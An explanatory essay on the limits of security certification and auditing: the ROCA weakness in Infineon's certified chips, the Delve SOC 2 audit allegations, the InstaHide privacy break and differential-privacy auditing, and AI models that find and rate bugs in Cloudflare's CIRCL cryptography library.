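Most organisations that buy security products see a certificate rather than a security proof. The certificate records that an evaluator followed a set procedure and that the product or company passed. In 2017 researchers showed that Infineon chips certified at one of the highest grades available had been producing weak RSA keys for years. In 2026 an anonymous customer accused Delve, a start-up selling AI-assisted compliance, of writing auditors' conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence.

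### How Infineon's chips built their primes

An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two large secret primes p and q. Anyone who can factor N can decrypt the owner's messages and forge the owner's signature. A device normally finds p by picking random numbers of the right length until one is prime. This is slow on a smart card, so the German chip maker Infineon supplied a software library with a faster method called "Fast Prime".

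Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out the method without seeing the library's code. They had noticed that the chips' primes left an uneven pattern of remainders when divided by small primes. Every prime turned out to have the form

p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M).

M is a known constant for each range of key sizes, the product of the first few dozen primes or more (2 × 3 × 5 × …). Only k and a are secret. The formula saves time because a number of this form is never divisible by the small primes in M, so the chip doesn't test candidates that would obviously fail. But it also removes most of the randomness. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but k has only 37 bits and a has 62, so an attacker faces 99 unknown bits per prime.

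The formula makes the keys easy to recognise. Any power of 65537 leaves a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, and of 1, 10 or 26 when divided by 37. The same is true of N, because the product of two powers of 65537 is another power of 65537. An ordinary N would pass the first check about one time in five and the second about one time in twelve. If the tester checks all the primes in M together, an ordinary 512-bit key passes with probability 2⁻¹⁵⁴. The test takes microseconds, and it correctly classified all of three million keys from Infineon's library and a million from other software. An attacker can use it to find vulnerable keys in a large public directory.

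To factor N, the researchers adapted a method by Don Coppersmith. If an attacker knows the remainder when p is divided by a number with more than a quarter as many bits as N, the method quickly finds the rest of p. The attacker guesses a, which gives the remainder on division by M, then runs Coppersmith's method to look for k. If the resulting p divides N, the key is broken. Otherwise the attacker tries the next a.

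Factoring a 2048-bit key this way would take about 2²⁵⁵ guesses. For keys of that size, M has 971 bits, but Coppersmith's method needs only a little over 512. Nemec and colleagues replaced M with one of its divisors, 553 bits long, chosen so that the powers of 65537 start repeating much sooner. The primes still fit the formula, and the number of guesses falls to about 2³⁴, each taking a fifth of a second.

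| Key size (bits) | Guesses | Longest time on one processor core | Highest cost on rented computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2¹⁹ | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 | 2²⁹ | 97 days | $76 |
| 2048 | 2³⁴ | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 | 2⁹⁹ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ years | $8 × 10²⁷ |
| 4096 | 2⁵⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁹ years | $4 × 10¹¹ |

On average, the attack takes half of each figure, and a thousand cores could finish the 2048-bit case in under two months. Keys of 3072 bits are harder to break than 4096-bit ones because the library used the same M for 3072 bits as for 2048, which left attackers less room to reduce it. SecurityWeek reported that other researchers soon made the attack faster than these estimates.

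The flaw became known as ROCA, and Nemec and colleagues estimated that it affected at least tens of millions of devices. Estonia was the clearest case, because its citizens use identity cards to sign documents, file taxes and vote online, and the country keeps a public directory of their keys. The researchers sampled about 130,000 citizens and found weak 2048-bit keys for 55% of them. All 4,414 "e-residents" in a second sample, who hold Estonian digital identity cards, had weak keys. Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and issued new certificates. According to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), officials had found no evidence of identity theft.

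### What the evaluators checked

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified Infineon's M7892 B11 chip on 11 September 2012 under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products (BSI, 2012). The certificate, BSI-DSZ-CC-0782-2012, covers the chip with version 1.02.013 of the RSA library. The US vulnerability database's entry on ROCA lists that version as flawed (NVD, *CVE-2017-15361*, 2017). The chip received the grade EAL 6 with one addition, on a scale that ends at 7. Infineon's Trusted Platform Modules, security chips built into PCs, held the lower grade EAL 4.

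The scheme's evaluators rate attacks by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment they require. BSI reported that the chip withstood attackers with "high attack potential", the strongest the scheme tests for. The laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, repeated Infineon's own tests with different settings, inspected the chip's layout, and tried to break in with and without physical tampering. EAL 6 also requires a formal model of the product's security policy. Like a security definition, the evaluation had an attacker with goals, powers and resources. But it put no bound on the attacker's chance of success, because it showed only that the laboratory's attacks had failed.

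BSI also wrote, in both the summary and the results, that the vulnerability assessment did not rate cryptographic algorithms that are suitable for encryption and decryption, or their implementation. It cited a clause in the German law that governs its work, and applied this exception to the chip's whole "Cryptographic Support" function, including RSA. BSI warned that 1024-bit RSA offers at most 80 bits of security, but gave no such warning about 2048-bit RSA, where Infineon's formula left an attacker with about 2³⁴ guesses.

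Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* gives a different impression by describing Fast Prime as a function that BSI had certified and adding that nobody discovered a mathematical weakness during certification. Both statements can be true, but the second offers little reassurance if nobody rated the mathematics.

In its post *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), the security company RSA argued that Infineon had probably exercised good diligence and that the flaw was subtle. This is fair about the factoring attack, which took real ingenuity, but less convincing about the missing randomness. Anyone with the formula could have counted the unknown bits, and Nemec and colleagues found the uneven remainders using only a large collection of keys, which an evaluator with sample chips could have produced. They also noticed that Fast Prime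 resembles a published method by Marc Joye and Pascal Paillier. The main difference is that Joye and Paillier's method, which does not have this vulnerability, uses a fresh random number where Infineon always used 65537.

The library also went into devices certified under FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. FIPS laboratories check a module against a list of requirements. According to Nemec and colleagues, one requirement is that p − 1 and p + 1 each have a factor of at least 101 bits, which blocks certain older ways of factoring N. The rule protects only against known attacks. It may even encourage the wrong kind of design, since Nemec and colleagues list it among the reasons manufacturers build primes from smaller pieces, though they think Infineon's motive was speed.

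The researchers warned Infineon in early February 2017 and went public in mid-October. BSI renewed the chip's certificate between those dates, on 5 September according to sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, a page from a certificate database. BSI had already renewed it once, and both the earlier certificate (BSI, 2015) and the later one (BSI, 2017) list RSA library 1.02.013. The listing alone doesn't establish that key generation was still among the evaluated functions. According to sec-certs, a further certificate in January 2018 lists a newer library as an alternative.

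*Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards* describes a similar failure before ROCA, in a Renesas chip that BSI had certified at EAL 4+ after tests by another recognised laboratory. Researchers factored more than 180 keys from Taiwanese identity cards that used the chip. More recently, heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that several BSI-certified products needed new software and recertification because an attacker could extract their signing keys from physical traces of the computation (a side channel).

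### The reports in Delve's spreadsheet

Delve sold help with a different kind of certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on how a company protects data, following standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The company describes its systems and lists its controls, such as reviewing who has access to a database or training new staff, and the auditor tests those controls and reports the results. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months. Delve also sold help with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

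A clean Type II report means that, in the auditor's opinion, the listed controls operated effectively during the period it covers. It does not mean that those were the right controls or that an attacker would fail. Jeff Brown, quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), said such a report "was never meant to be a security guarantee".

Delve's founders claimed that AI made the process fast and that customers needed to do little work. In December 2025, hundreds of customers received an email saying that a spreadsheet linking to their confidential reports was open to the public. On 19 March 2026, one of these customers published a long investigation under a pseudonym. The investigation, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), alleged that the company supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, marked checks as passed for employees who had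 not done them, and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, leaving the audit firms only to sign them.

Some of these claims are better supported than others. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed in an email to customers that human error had exposed a document with links to "draft audit reports". DeepDelver posted the files, so others can check the counts. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contain the same sentence about security software. All 259 Type II reports state that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents "because there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing. They all also state that the company had made no significant changes to people or their roles, and that no customer had left.

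Identical facts are harder to explain than identical wording, which doesn't prove fraud because auditors use templates too. Suppose each company independently had a 95% chance of making no significant staff changes during the audit period, which is a generous assumption for start-ups. The chance that all 259 made none would be about two in a million. DeepDelver also found drafts with finished test results and conclusions for customers who had not yet described their own systems.

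These were drafts, and the counts don't show whether auditors later replaced the ready-made text with their own findings. If they did, the text was only a badly designed template, but if they signed it unchanged, the reports were false. DeepDelver's evidence on which happened is mostly testimony from customers and research into the audit firms.

Delve denies fraud. Infinity Compliance quotes it as saying, "We have never signed an audit report", and Delve maintains that independent auditors review the evidence and reach the final opinion. Delve also says, according to IANS, that its pre-filled materials were standard templates and that customers could choose their own auditors. Kaushik called the anonymous posts a mix of "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper.

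In early April 2026 the start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its programme. *The Delve Scandal* (2026), published by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, quotes a leaked message in which Y Combinator's head explains that founders have to be able to trust each other. By then Delve had also been accused of passing off another start-up's open-source software as its own. According to a TechCrunch report summarised by UDLAP, a Mexican university, Delve promised to drop substandard audit firms and offer customers free re-audits, and Kaushik admitted that it "grew too fast and fell short". WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a later class action.

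TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve had handled the certifications of Context AI, which had just disclosed a breach. The breach is weak evidence against the certifications, because companies with honest SOC 2 reports also get hacked.

An audit can be fast and still follow the AICPA's rules. As DeepDelver summarises the standards, auditors must be independent of the company they examine, both in fact and in appearance. They must also design their own tests, weigh the evidence and form their own conclusions. Software can collect the evidence in an afternoon under these rules, but the compliance vendor cannot write the conclusions in advance, however long the audit takes.

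### When the audited party wants to pass

An audit can be modeled as a security game in which the attacker is the company under audit. The company wins if it gets a clean report even though its controls do not work. It describes its own systems, proposes the controls, supplies the evidence, and chooses and pays the auditor. AI developers who hire their own auditors would have most of the same powers.

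An auditor who sees only what the company submits can't win this game against a competent forger. If forged screenshots look exactly like genuine ones, the auditor has to give both the same verdict. An auditor who passes honest companies must then pass the forgers too, and so has completeness but no soundness.

The auditor can do better by choosing what to look at. IANS advises companies to pick five to ten of their published security claims at random and verify that the evidence exists. If half of a long list of controls are missing, five random checks will miss the problem about 3% of the time. If one in twenty is missing, ten checks will all pass about 60% of the time. These bounds hold only if the auditor looks directly at the systems and the company has no time to fake what the auditor asks for.

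DeepDelver's story also shows that a false pass may meet little resistance. The company wanted to close sales, and Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 to get the contract. When doubts arose, the founders pointed to well-known customers who had passed the same way. By DeepDelver's account, the company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and "kept our mouths shut" about false answers to a customer's security questionnaire. The people who stood to lose were the company's customers who relied on the report, and they had no part in producing it.

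Infineon also commissioned its own evaluation, so the same incentive existed. But nothing suggests that Infineon hid the formula from the laboratory, and BSI, a government agency, supervised the work and issued the certificate. A more suspicious evaluator with the same instructions would probably have missed ROCA as well. Random checks of individual chips would not have helped either, because every chip worked as designed. To find the flaw, an evaluator had to ask how many different primes the method could produce.

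A formal definition would have helped raise that question, but not answer it. Security proofs for RSA-based schemes assume that the underlying problem is hard for keys generated in a specified way, usually from random primes. Infineon's chips generated keys differently, so such a proof would not have applied to them, much as the Bluetooth proof did not apply to real Bluetooth devices. Nemec and colleagues propose having two independent implementations generate each key jointly, so that a flaw in one would not be enough to break the key, even if nobody had spotted the difference.

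Certifiers can reply that they never promised what critics say they failed to deliver. BSI stated that its certificate was neither an endorsement nor a warranty, that it applied to one version at one date, and that users should plan for reassessment as attacks improve. The work it covered was also useful, because somebody has to check that a bank card resists probing and that a company revokes the passwords of people who leave, and few buyers could do it themselves. ROCA did not defeat the chip's physical protections, and Infineon's encryption and signing functions were sound when given good keys.

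This defence is accurate for Infineon's certificate, but it relies on readers understanding how much the exception left out. BSI's report describes the chip as intended for applications with the "highest security requirements", and a government choosing identity cards could reasonably assume that these included sound keys. The exception was stated openly, but it excluded the soundness of the keys, on which every signature depended. A grade labelled on the front page as not covering cryptography would have served buyers better.

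The same defence does not work for Delve's reports if DeepDelver is right. A certificate that attests only to controls and effort still has value when an auditor has made the effort. But if the auditors signed conclusions that Delve had written in advance, customers paid for a record of tests that nobody had carried out.

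## InstaHide and differential privacy: a privacy claim without a definition and one with it

Infineon's evaluators described the attacker they had in mind but put no bound on the attacker's success. Researchers who propose ways to keep training data private sometimes do neither. In 2020 a team at Princeton published InstaHide, a way to disguise private images so that others could train an image classifier on them. Within months another team had recovered the images, but the two teams disagreed about what the attack had refuted because InstaHide's designers had not defined privacy. Differential privacy, an older approach, starts from a definition. When researchers showed that one implementation of it leaked far more than its developers had claimed, the developers accepted the result.

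### How InstaHide disguised images

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) designed InstaHide so that hospitals and similar organisations could train a model together without showing each other their images. Methods that compute on encrypted data can do this, but they slow training enormously. InstaHide instead encodes each private image in three quick steps.

1. Pick one other private image at random, and k − 2 images from a large public collection. The total number of images, k, is usually between 4 and 6.
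2. Blend the k images pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1. Blend the labels of the two private images with the same weights they have in the picture.
3. Flip the sign of each pixel with probability one half. Pixel values here run from −1 to 1, so this changes the colours unpredictably.

The owner repeats this with fresh random choices for every pass through the training data, so each private image appears in dozens of encodings. A classifier trained on the encodings reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training reached 95%, and training with differential privacy reached 72%.

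Huang and colleagues knew that blending alone was unsafe, because an attacker can compare a blend with each public image, find the ones it contains and subtract them. They expected the sign flips to prevent this and force the attacker to try whole combinations of public images, about 10²⁸ of them with ten million public images and k = 6. They linked the attacker's task to a problem believed to be hard for arbitrary lists of numbers, but conceded that photographs are not arbitrary. They also tried several attacks without success, and published a challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images.

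The work won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize, a $50,000 award for which Nokia received 208 proposals (Schultz, 2020, *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team*).

### How the images came back

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered close copies of all 100 images in the challenge.

1. They replaced every pixel with its absolute value. A random sign carries no information, so this loses nothing, and it makes different encodings of the same image comparable.
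2. They trained a neural network to judge whether two encodings share a private image. It was right 91% of the time, and a second network that compared an encoding with four others at once was right 96% of the time.
3. They used these judgements to sort the encodings into 100 groups, one for each private image. Every encoding belongs to two groups because it contains two private images.
4. They read the blending weights off the labels, which InstaHide publishes.
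5. They searched for the 100 images that would best explain all the encodings, treating the public images as random noise that averages out.

The last step makes the estimate of 10²⁸ combinations irrelevant, because it measures the work needed to identify the public images, and this attack never identifies them. Mixing in more public images even helps the attacker, because the sum of many images looks more like random noise.

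Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, reported that the attack took about 12 hours on one graphics processor and cost less than $20. In a separate attack, the team spent about $4 on computing to recover the internal state of the ordinary random number generator behind the challenge's sign flips. That second attack would have failed if InstaHide had published absolute values.

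Georgia Tech's *Nokia Announces 2020 Bell Labs Prize Winners* dates Nokia's award ceremony to 3 December. The main attack had been public for about a month by then. Carlini later added that InstaHide's designers had told the prize committee about the attack.

### What the attack refuted

Carlini further objected that InstaHide's designers had made no claim anyone could refute, because they called it private without saying what an attacker should be unable to do. A critic could only guess at a definition and show that InstaHide failed it, and the designers could always reply that they had meant something else. The challenge did supply a test, but it appeared four months after the paper. Carlini also pointed out that the hardness result shows only that some set of images would be hard to recover, which doesn't help a patient whose scan is not in that set.

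InstaHide's privacy claim does have a partial definition. The version of the InstaHide paper that replies to the attack conjectures that it is hard to tell which encodings came from a given image, and hard to recover the image. Carlini and colleagues did both. But the conjecture doesn't specify how much computation the attacker has or what chance of success would count as a break, so people could still argue about whether the attack refuted it.

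Huang and colleagues replied that the attack applied to the "most vulnerable application" of InstaHide, in which the attacker sees the encodings. They wrote that in more typical use an attacker would see only gradients, the model adjustments that each participant computes from its encodings. They added that the attack's running time grows with the cube of the number of private images, and that the attack can't start from a single encoding. Sanjeev Arora, the senior member of the team, wrote that InstaHide "was never intended to be a mission-critical encryption like RSA". His colleague Zhao Song told Schultz that "a secure system is not something that you can break or not break" and that the question is how quickly an attacker can break it.

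Song has a point, since concrete security in cryptography measures the resources an attack requires. But InstaHide did badly by that measure, because its designers estimated 10²⁸ combinations and an attack broke it for $20.

The reply about gradients is weaker than it looks. The original paper argued that anything an attacker sees during training can be computed from the encodings, so training is safe if the encodings are. This reduction is valid, but the attack showed that the encodings are not safe. The gradient setting is left with only the heuristic assurance that nobody had yet published an attack on it. The paper also suggested that participants with little computing power could send their encodings to a central server, the use that Huang and colleagues later called the most vulnerable.

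Carlini and colleagues also described an attack that needs only one encoding of each image, rather than many, if the attacker has the public collection. In a test with k = 4, it identified all three public images in 69% of cases. *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* reports that randomly altering the images before encoding them easily defeats the original attack, and then breaks the changed scheme with a new attack. InstaHide had no formal definition of privacy, so nobody could say when these repairs and attacks should end.

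### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. It applies to any randomised procedure M that takes a dataset and produces an output, such as an algorithm that trains a model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

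Under this definition, changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. Some authors obtain D′ by replacing a record and others by adding or removing one, which can change ε by a factor of two.

The usual way to train a model with this property is DP-SGD. At each step it limits how far any single example can move the model, then adds random noise in proportion to that limit. A proof gives values of ε and δ for a given amount of noise and number of steps.

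The definition can also be written as a security game.

1. The attacker chooses n − 1 training records and two candidates for the last place, z₀ and z₁.
2. The challenger picks a hidden bit b at random and trains a model on the n − 1 records and z_b.
3. The attacker receives the model and guesses b.

This resembles the encryption game, with records in place of messages. But the attacker here knows every record except one and has unlimited computing power, so the guarantee needs no hardness assumption. If δ is zero, the attacker guesses correctly with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This bound is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.97% for ε = 8, so a proof with ε = 8 gives a precise but very weak guarantee.

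The attacker in this game sees only the finished model. InstaHide was also meant to hide images from whoever does the training, which DP-SGD in its usual form doesn't attempt. Because the schemes protect against different attackers, and only DP-SGD comes with a measure of how much protection it gives, we can learn little about which offers the better trade-off between accuracy and privacy by comparing their accuracy (90% for InstaHide, 72% for DP-SGD).

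### From an attack to a number

The definition makes attacks informative because it limits two rates at once. The true-positive rate (TPR) is how often the attacker answers z₁ when the model was trained on z₁, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is how often it answers z₁ when the model was trained on z₀. If S is the set of models that lead the attacker to answer z₁, the definition becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, and so ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

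Suppose an attack has 30% true positives and 1% false positives, with δ close to zero. Then ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4. A claim of ε = 1 would be false, because it allows at most 2.7% true positives at that false-positive rate. Yet the attack looks mediocre, since it misses 70% of the cases it is looking for and is right only 64.5% of the time overall. That accuracy alone would establish only ε ≥ 0.6. The separate rates give a stronger bound because the attacker is rarely wrong when it answers z₁.

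*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) used this inequality to test the published code for a training method called Backpropagation Clipping. The method's claimed guarantee was ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for a model that recognised handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy. At that ε, an attack's true-positive rate can be at most about 1.23 times its false-positive rate.

The auditors took a picture of a digit, gave it the wrong label and drew a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models on the standard data and another 100,000 on the same data plus this picture. For each model they measured the loss on the picture, which is low when the model has learned the wrong label, and guessed that the picture had been in the training data if the loss was below 2.64. They had chosen the picture and the threshold using models from earlier runs, which they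 discarded so that the choice wouldn't bias the result.

The guess was "present" for 4,922 of the models that had seen the picture and for 174 of those that had not. After a very cautious allowance for chance, these counts gave ε > 2.79, more than ten times the claimed 0.21. Training a thousand models, which would take about eight hours on one processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

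The auditors then read the code and found that it divided by the batch size one time too many. With batches of 4,096 examples, this made the noise 4,096 times too small. The error was in the implementation, much as with WPA2, where Wi-Fi devices performed a step that the proof had left out. The authors agreed with the analysis and increased the noise, which made the model considerably less accurate. Carlini and Florian Tramèr had also worked on the InstaHide attack, but this time the privacy claim included a number, which the audit's attack contradicted.

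### Auditing with one training run

Training a thousand large models to audit one is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Thomas Steinke and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that trains only one. The auditor prepares many test records, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training the model, the auditor guesses which canaries were included, and may skip the doubtful ones. If the training is ε-differentially private, with δ = 0, the number of correct guesses can't reliably exceed the number of heads from flipping a biased coin once per guess, where the probability of heads is e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

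For example, if 800 of 1,000 guesses are right, the coin's bias is at least about 78% with 95% confidence, so ε is at least about 1.25. If all 1,000 are right, the same calculation gives ε ≥ 5.8, the highest bound possible with 1,000 guesses. The guesses also need special treatment because they all concern the same model. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a set of auditing tools, notes that one of its methods for computing confidence intervals assumes independence, which training on all the canaries together breaks.

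Later work mostly tries to get a higher bound from the same single run. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) uses stronger guessing methods and raises the bound up to threefold in some settings. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, point out that turning each canary's signal into a yes or no discards information. They add up the signals instead and get tighter bounds when the auditor can watch the training from inside. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, report bounds that match the true ε for several algorithms.

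But some published bounds were too high. Steinke and colleagues computed a bound for several numbers of guesses and reported the largest, which favours lucky results. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) repeats their experiment with a correction, which lowers the bound by 34% when the true guarantee is ε = 1 and by 13% when it is ε = 8. The paper also notes that one-run audits are not yet tight for auditors who see only a model's outputs, as most outsiders do.

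### Why an audit can't certify privacy

Even a perfectly executed audit gives only a lower bound on ε. The definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every attacker, and the worst case among them sets the true ε. An audit tries one attack on a few records. If that attack shows that ε is at least 2, a better one may show that it is at least 5, but no attack can show that it is at most 5. Tramèr and colleagues note that if their altered picture had failed to expose the leak, that would not have confirmed the model's privacy, because another picture might have succeeded.

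An upper bound has to cover attacks that nobody has tried, so it needs a proof. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) therefore argues that any differentially private algorithm should come with one. The proof covers the algorithm as written, while the audit tests the program that runs, so each can catch problems the other misses. If the audited lower bound exceeds the proved upper bound, either the proof or the code is wrong. If the two bounds are close, the true leakage is known quite precisely. If they are far apart, the attack may be weak or the proved bound may be too loose, and the audit doesn't show which.

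A developer who reports a low audited ε without a proof has reported only that an attack failed. This is a clean audit report that includes a number, which readers may mistake for a guarantee.

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) argues that testing only inputs and outputs works poorly for long chains of different components. It proposes a "privacy debugger" that developers would use while writing the software.

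### Does privacy rule out a useful model?

Villa and colleagues, who adapt security games to AI agents, argue against requiring the game above to be impossible to win, because a model that keeps every record secret in this sense can't be useful. Their example is a classifier trained on n labelled pictures to tell cats from dogs. Let p be the probability that the classifier labels a new picture correctly, and let α be the largest advantage over one half that any attacker has in the game.

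1. Start with n correctly labelled pictures. The trained model gives a new picture its correct label with probability p.
2. Swap the label of one training picture, so that a cat becomes a "dog" or the reverse, and train again. The two datasets differ in one record, so the probability of the correct label can change by at most 2α. Otherwise an attacker could win the game more often by testing the model on a new picture.
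3. Repeat until all n labels are swapped. The total change is at most 2nα.
4. The model has now learned that cats are called "dogs". If the algorithm treats the two names alike, it gives the original correct label with probability only 1 − p.

The difference between p and 1 − p is therefore at most 2nα, so p ≤ 1/2 + nα. Cryptographers usually require an advantage α small enough that nα is negligible, in which case the classifier does hardly better than flipping a coin.

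The proof is correct, but its bound is useful only when the attacker's advantage α is extremely small. Once α reaches 1/(2n), the bound on p is 1 and rules out nothing. With 10,000 pictures, this happens when the attacker guesses correctly 50.005% of the time. For small values, and with δ at zero, an advantage of α corresponds to an ε of about 4α, so ε must be below about 2/n, or 0.0002 in this example, for the bound to rule anything out.

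Applying the definition of differential privacy directly to all n swaps gives a tighter limit, p ≤ e^(nε)/(1 + e^(nε)). This allows 52.5% accuracy at ε = 0.1/n, 88% at 2/n and more than 99.99% at 10/n. The coin-flipping conclusion holds only when ε is well below 1/n. The values in the audits above, from 0.21 to 8, are thousands of times larger.

Differential privacy deliberately allows an attacker a small but non-negligible advantage, which leaves room for useful results. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of smokers among 10,000 patients, with enough random noise to guarantee ε = 0.1. The count will be off by about ten on average, which hardly matters for planning. An attacker who knows whether every other patient smokes has at most a 52.5% chance of guessing correctly about the last one. Likewise, a classifier trained with differential privacy can learn what cats look like from features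 that thousands of pictures share.

Carlini and colleagues had used the same step-by-step argument in 2020 to show that if an encoding lets someone train a classifier with 51% accuracy, some attacker has an advantage of at least about 1/(3n). They concluded that such encodings can't match the guarantees of cryptography, which is as much as the argument supports. Villa and colleagues go too far when they conclude that existing approaches to the confidentiality of training data "fundamentally conflict" with usefulness. Differentially private training does reduce accuracy, from 95% to 72% on CIFAR-10, but that drop comes from the noise needed at practical values of ε and doesn't follow from this argument.

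Villa and colleagues have a better argument that doesn't depend on the proof, which is that the game treats every record as confidential. They call this overkill because most training data needs no protection. Developers could instead remove confidential records before training, handle them separately, or block outputs that reveal them. Someone would then have to decide which information is confidential, and Villa and colleagues acknowledge that this is another classification problem for an AI system. Differential privacy avoids that decision by giving every record the same protection, but this reduces accuracy.

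## AI auditors reading code: bugs found and verdicts of safe

The developers of the privacy code had claimed a value of ε, which the researchers who audited it could try to refute. Most software comes with no such number. An AI model that audits a program usually has only the code, so it must work out what the program should do before it can look for ways to make it do something else. Models have become good at this. People have confirmed many of the bugs that models report, but a report that code is safe gives them much less to check.

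### Bugs in a cryptography library

zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1* describes seven bugs that AI auditors found in CIRCL, an experimental cryptography library from the internet company Cloudflare. zkSecurity audits cryptographic software and is developing an AI auditor called zkao, so it has an interest in good results. But Cloudflare has fixed all seven bugs and paid bounties for most of them.

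The firm ran general-purpose language models with either a simple prompt or written guidance from its own experts. With the guidance, Claude Opus 4.6 found five of the bugs and GPT-5.3 found one. zkao then found the seventh.

| Bug | Model's severity rating | Cloudflare's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding errors give people wrong shares of a split RSA key | Critical | Low |
| Whoever offers a proof can choose how strict the check is | High | Low |
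| Combined signatures lack a check that the messages differ | Medium | High |
| A valid proof also passes for a related false statement | High | Low |
| A mode that requires a shared key accepts an empty one | Medium | Medium (already reported) |
| Overflow and rounding spoil signatures made with a split RSA key | High | Medium |
| Any user's key opens any message in attribute-based encryption | Critical | Critical |

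In attribute-based encryption, the sender locks a message with a policy, such as "works in finance AND is based in the US", and only someone whose key carries both attributes should be able to open it. The software splits a secret between the two halves of each AND. One half should get a random number r and the other the secret minus r, so that neither share reveals the secret alone. CIRCL's code gave one half the whole secret and the other half zero. It also placed every policy inside an extra AND whose first half every user's key satisfies, so any key could open any message. Ordinary tests would not have exposed the bug, because the two shares still added up to the secret and authorized users could still read their messages.

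The false-statement bug came from a combination of two details that looked harmless. CIRCL includes a proof that two pairs of numbers share the same secret exponent. To check a proof, the software hashes the statement to get a number c, then raises g, one of the numbers in the statement, to the power c. An attacker can take someone else's valid proof and replace g with −g, which makes the statement false. The software drops the minus sign before hashing, so c stays the same. If c is even, (−g)ᶜ equals gᶜ, and the false statement passes the check. The attack works on about half of all honest proofs.

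Traditional tools struggle with bugs like these. A fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, detects a bug when the program crashes or fails in some other obvious way, so it can miss a program that decrypts a message for the wrong person without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that breaks the implicit rules for how the software should work. The company's researchers tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best.

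Models can also search large amounts of code. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source programs before its release in February 2026. The model had standard debugging tools and fuzzers but no special instructions.

### What people still had to confirm

People validated each of those 500 vulnerabilities. Staff at zkSecurity likewise treated the models' reports on CIRCL as only candidates. They checked that each bug was real and exploitable, and simplified the demonstration code where necessary, before reporting the bug to Cloudflare.

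Staff also had to judge how serious each bug was. The models' ratings matched Cloudflare's in two of seven cases, were higher in four and lower in one. Cloudflare's ratings reflect the danger to its own services, so they are not a neutral standard. It gave a low rating to the bug that lets people choose how strictly the software checks their proofs, which makes the proofs worthless. The same bug could seriously harm another company that uses the code.

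The bug that the model underrated concerns BLS signatures, which let many people's signatures be combined into one. In the mode CIRCL used, this is secure only if all the messages differ. Otherwise an attacker can register a public key computed from a victim's key and forge a combined signature that appears to come from both. The model described this attack correctly but rated the bug as medium, because the rules for this mode leave it to the calling program to check that the messages differ.

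Whether a function is vulnerable often depends on its callers. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, conclude that a yes-or-no verdict on an isolated function is invalid. Their tool, CREED, prompts a model to infer what the developer assumed and when that assumption would fail. For example, one login function returned the same error for an unknown user and a wrong password, presumably so that strangers couldn't learn who had an account. But it took longer to respond when the account existed, which revealed the same information. In a test on 50 recent vulnerabilities, CREED correctly explained 39. A person would have had to read up to 7.9 reports for each correctly explained vulnerability, compared with 11.3 for the strongest rival tool.

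zkSecurity scanned more than 200 cryptographic projects and got over a thousand candidate findings, more than its experts could check promptly. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

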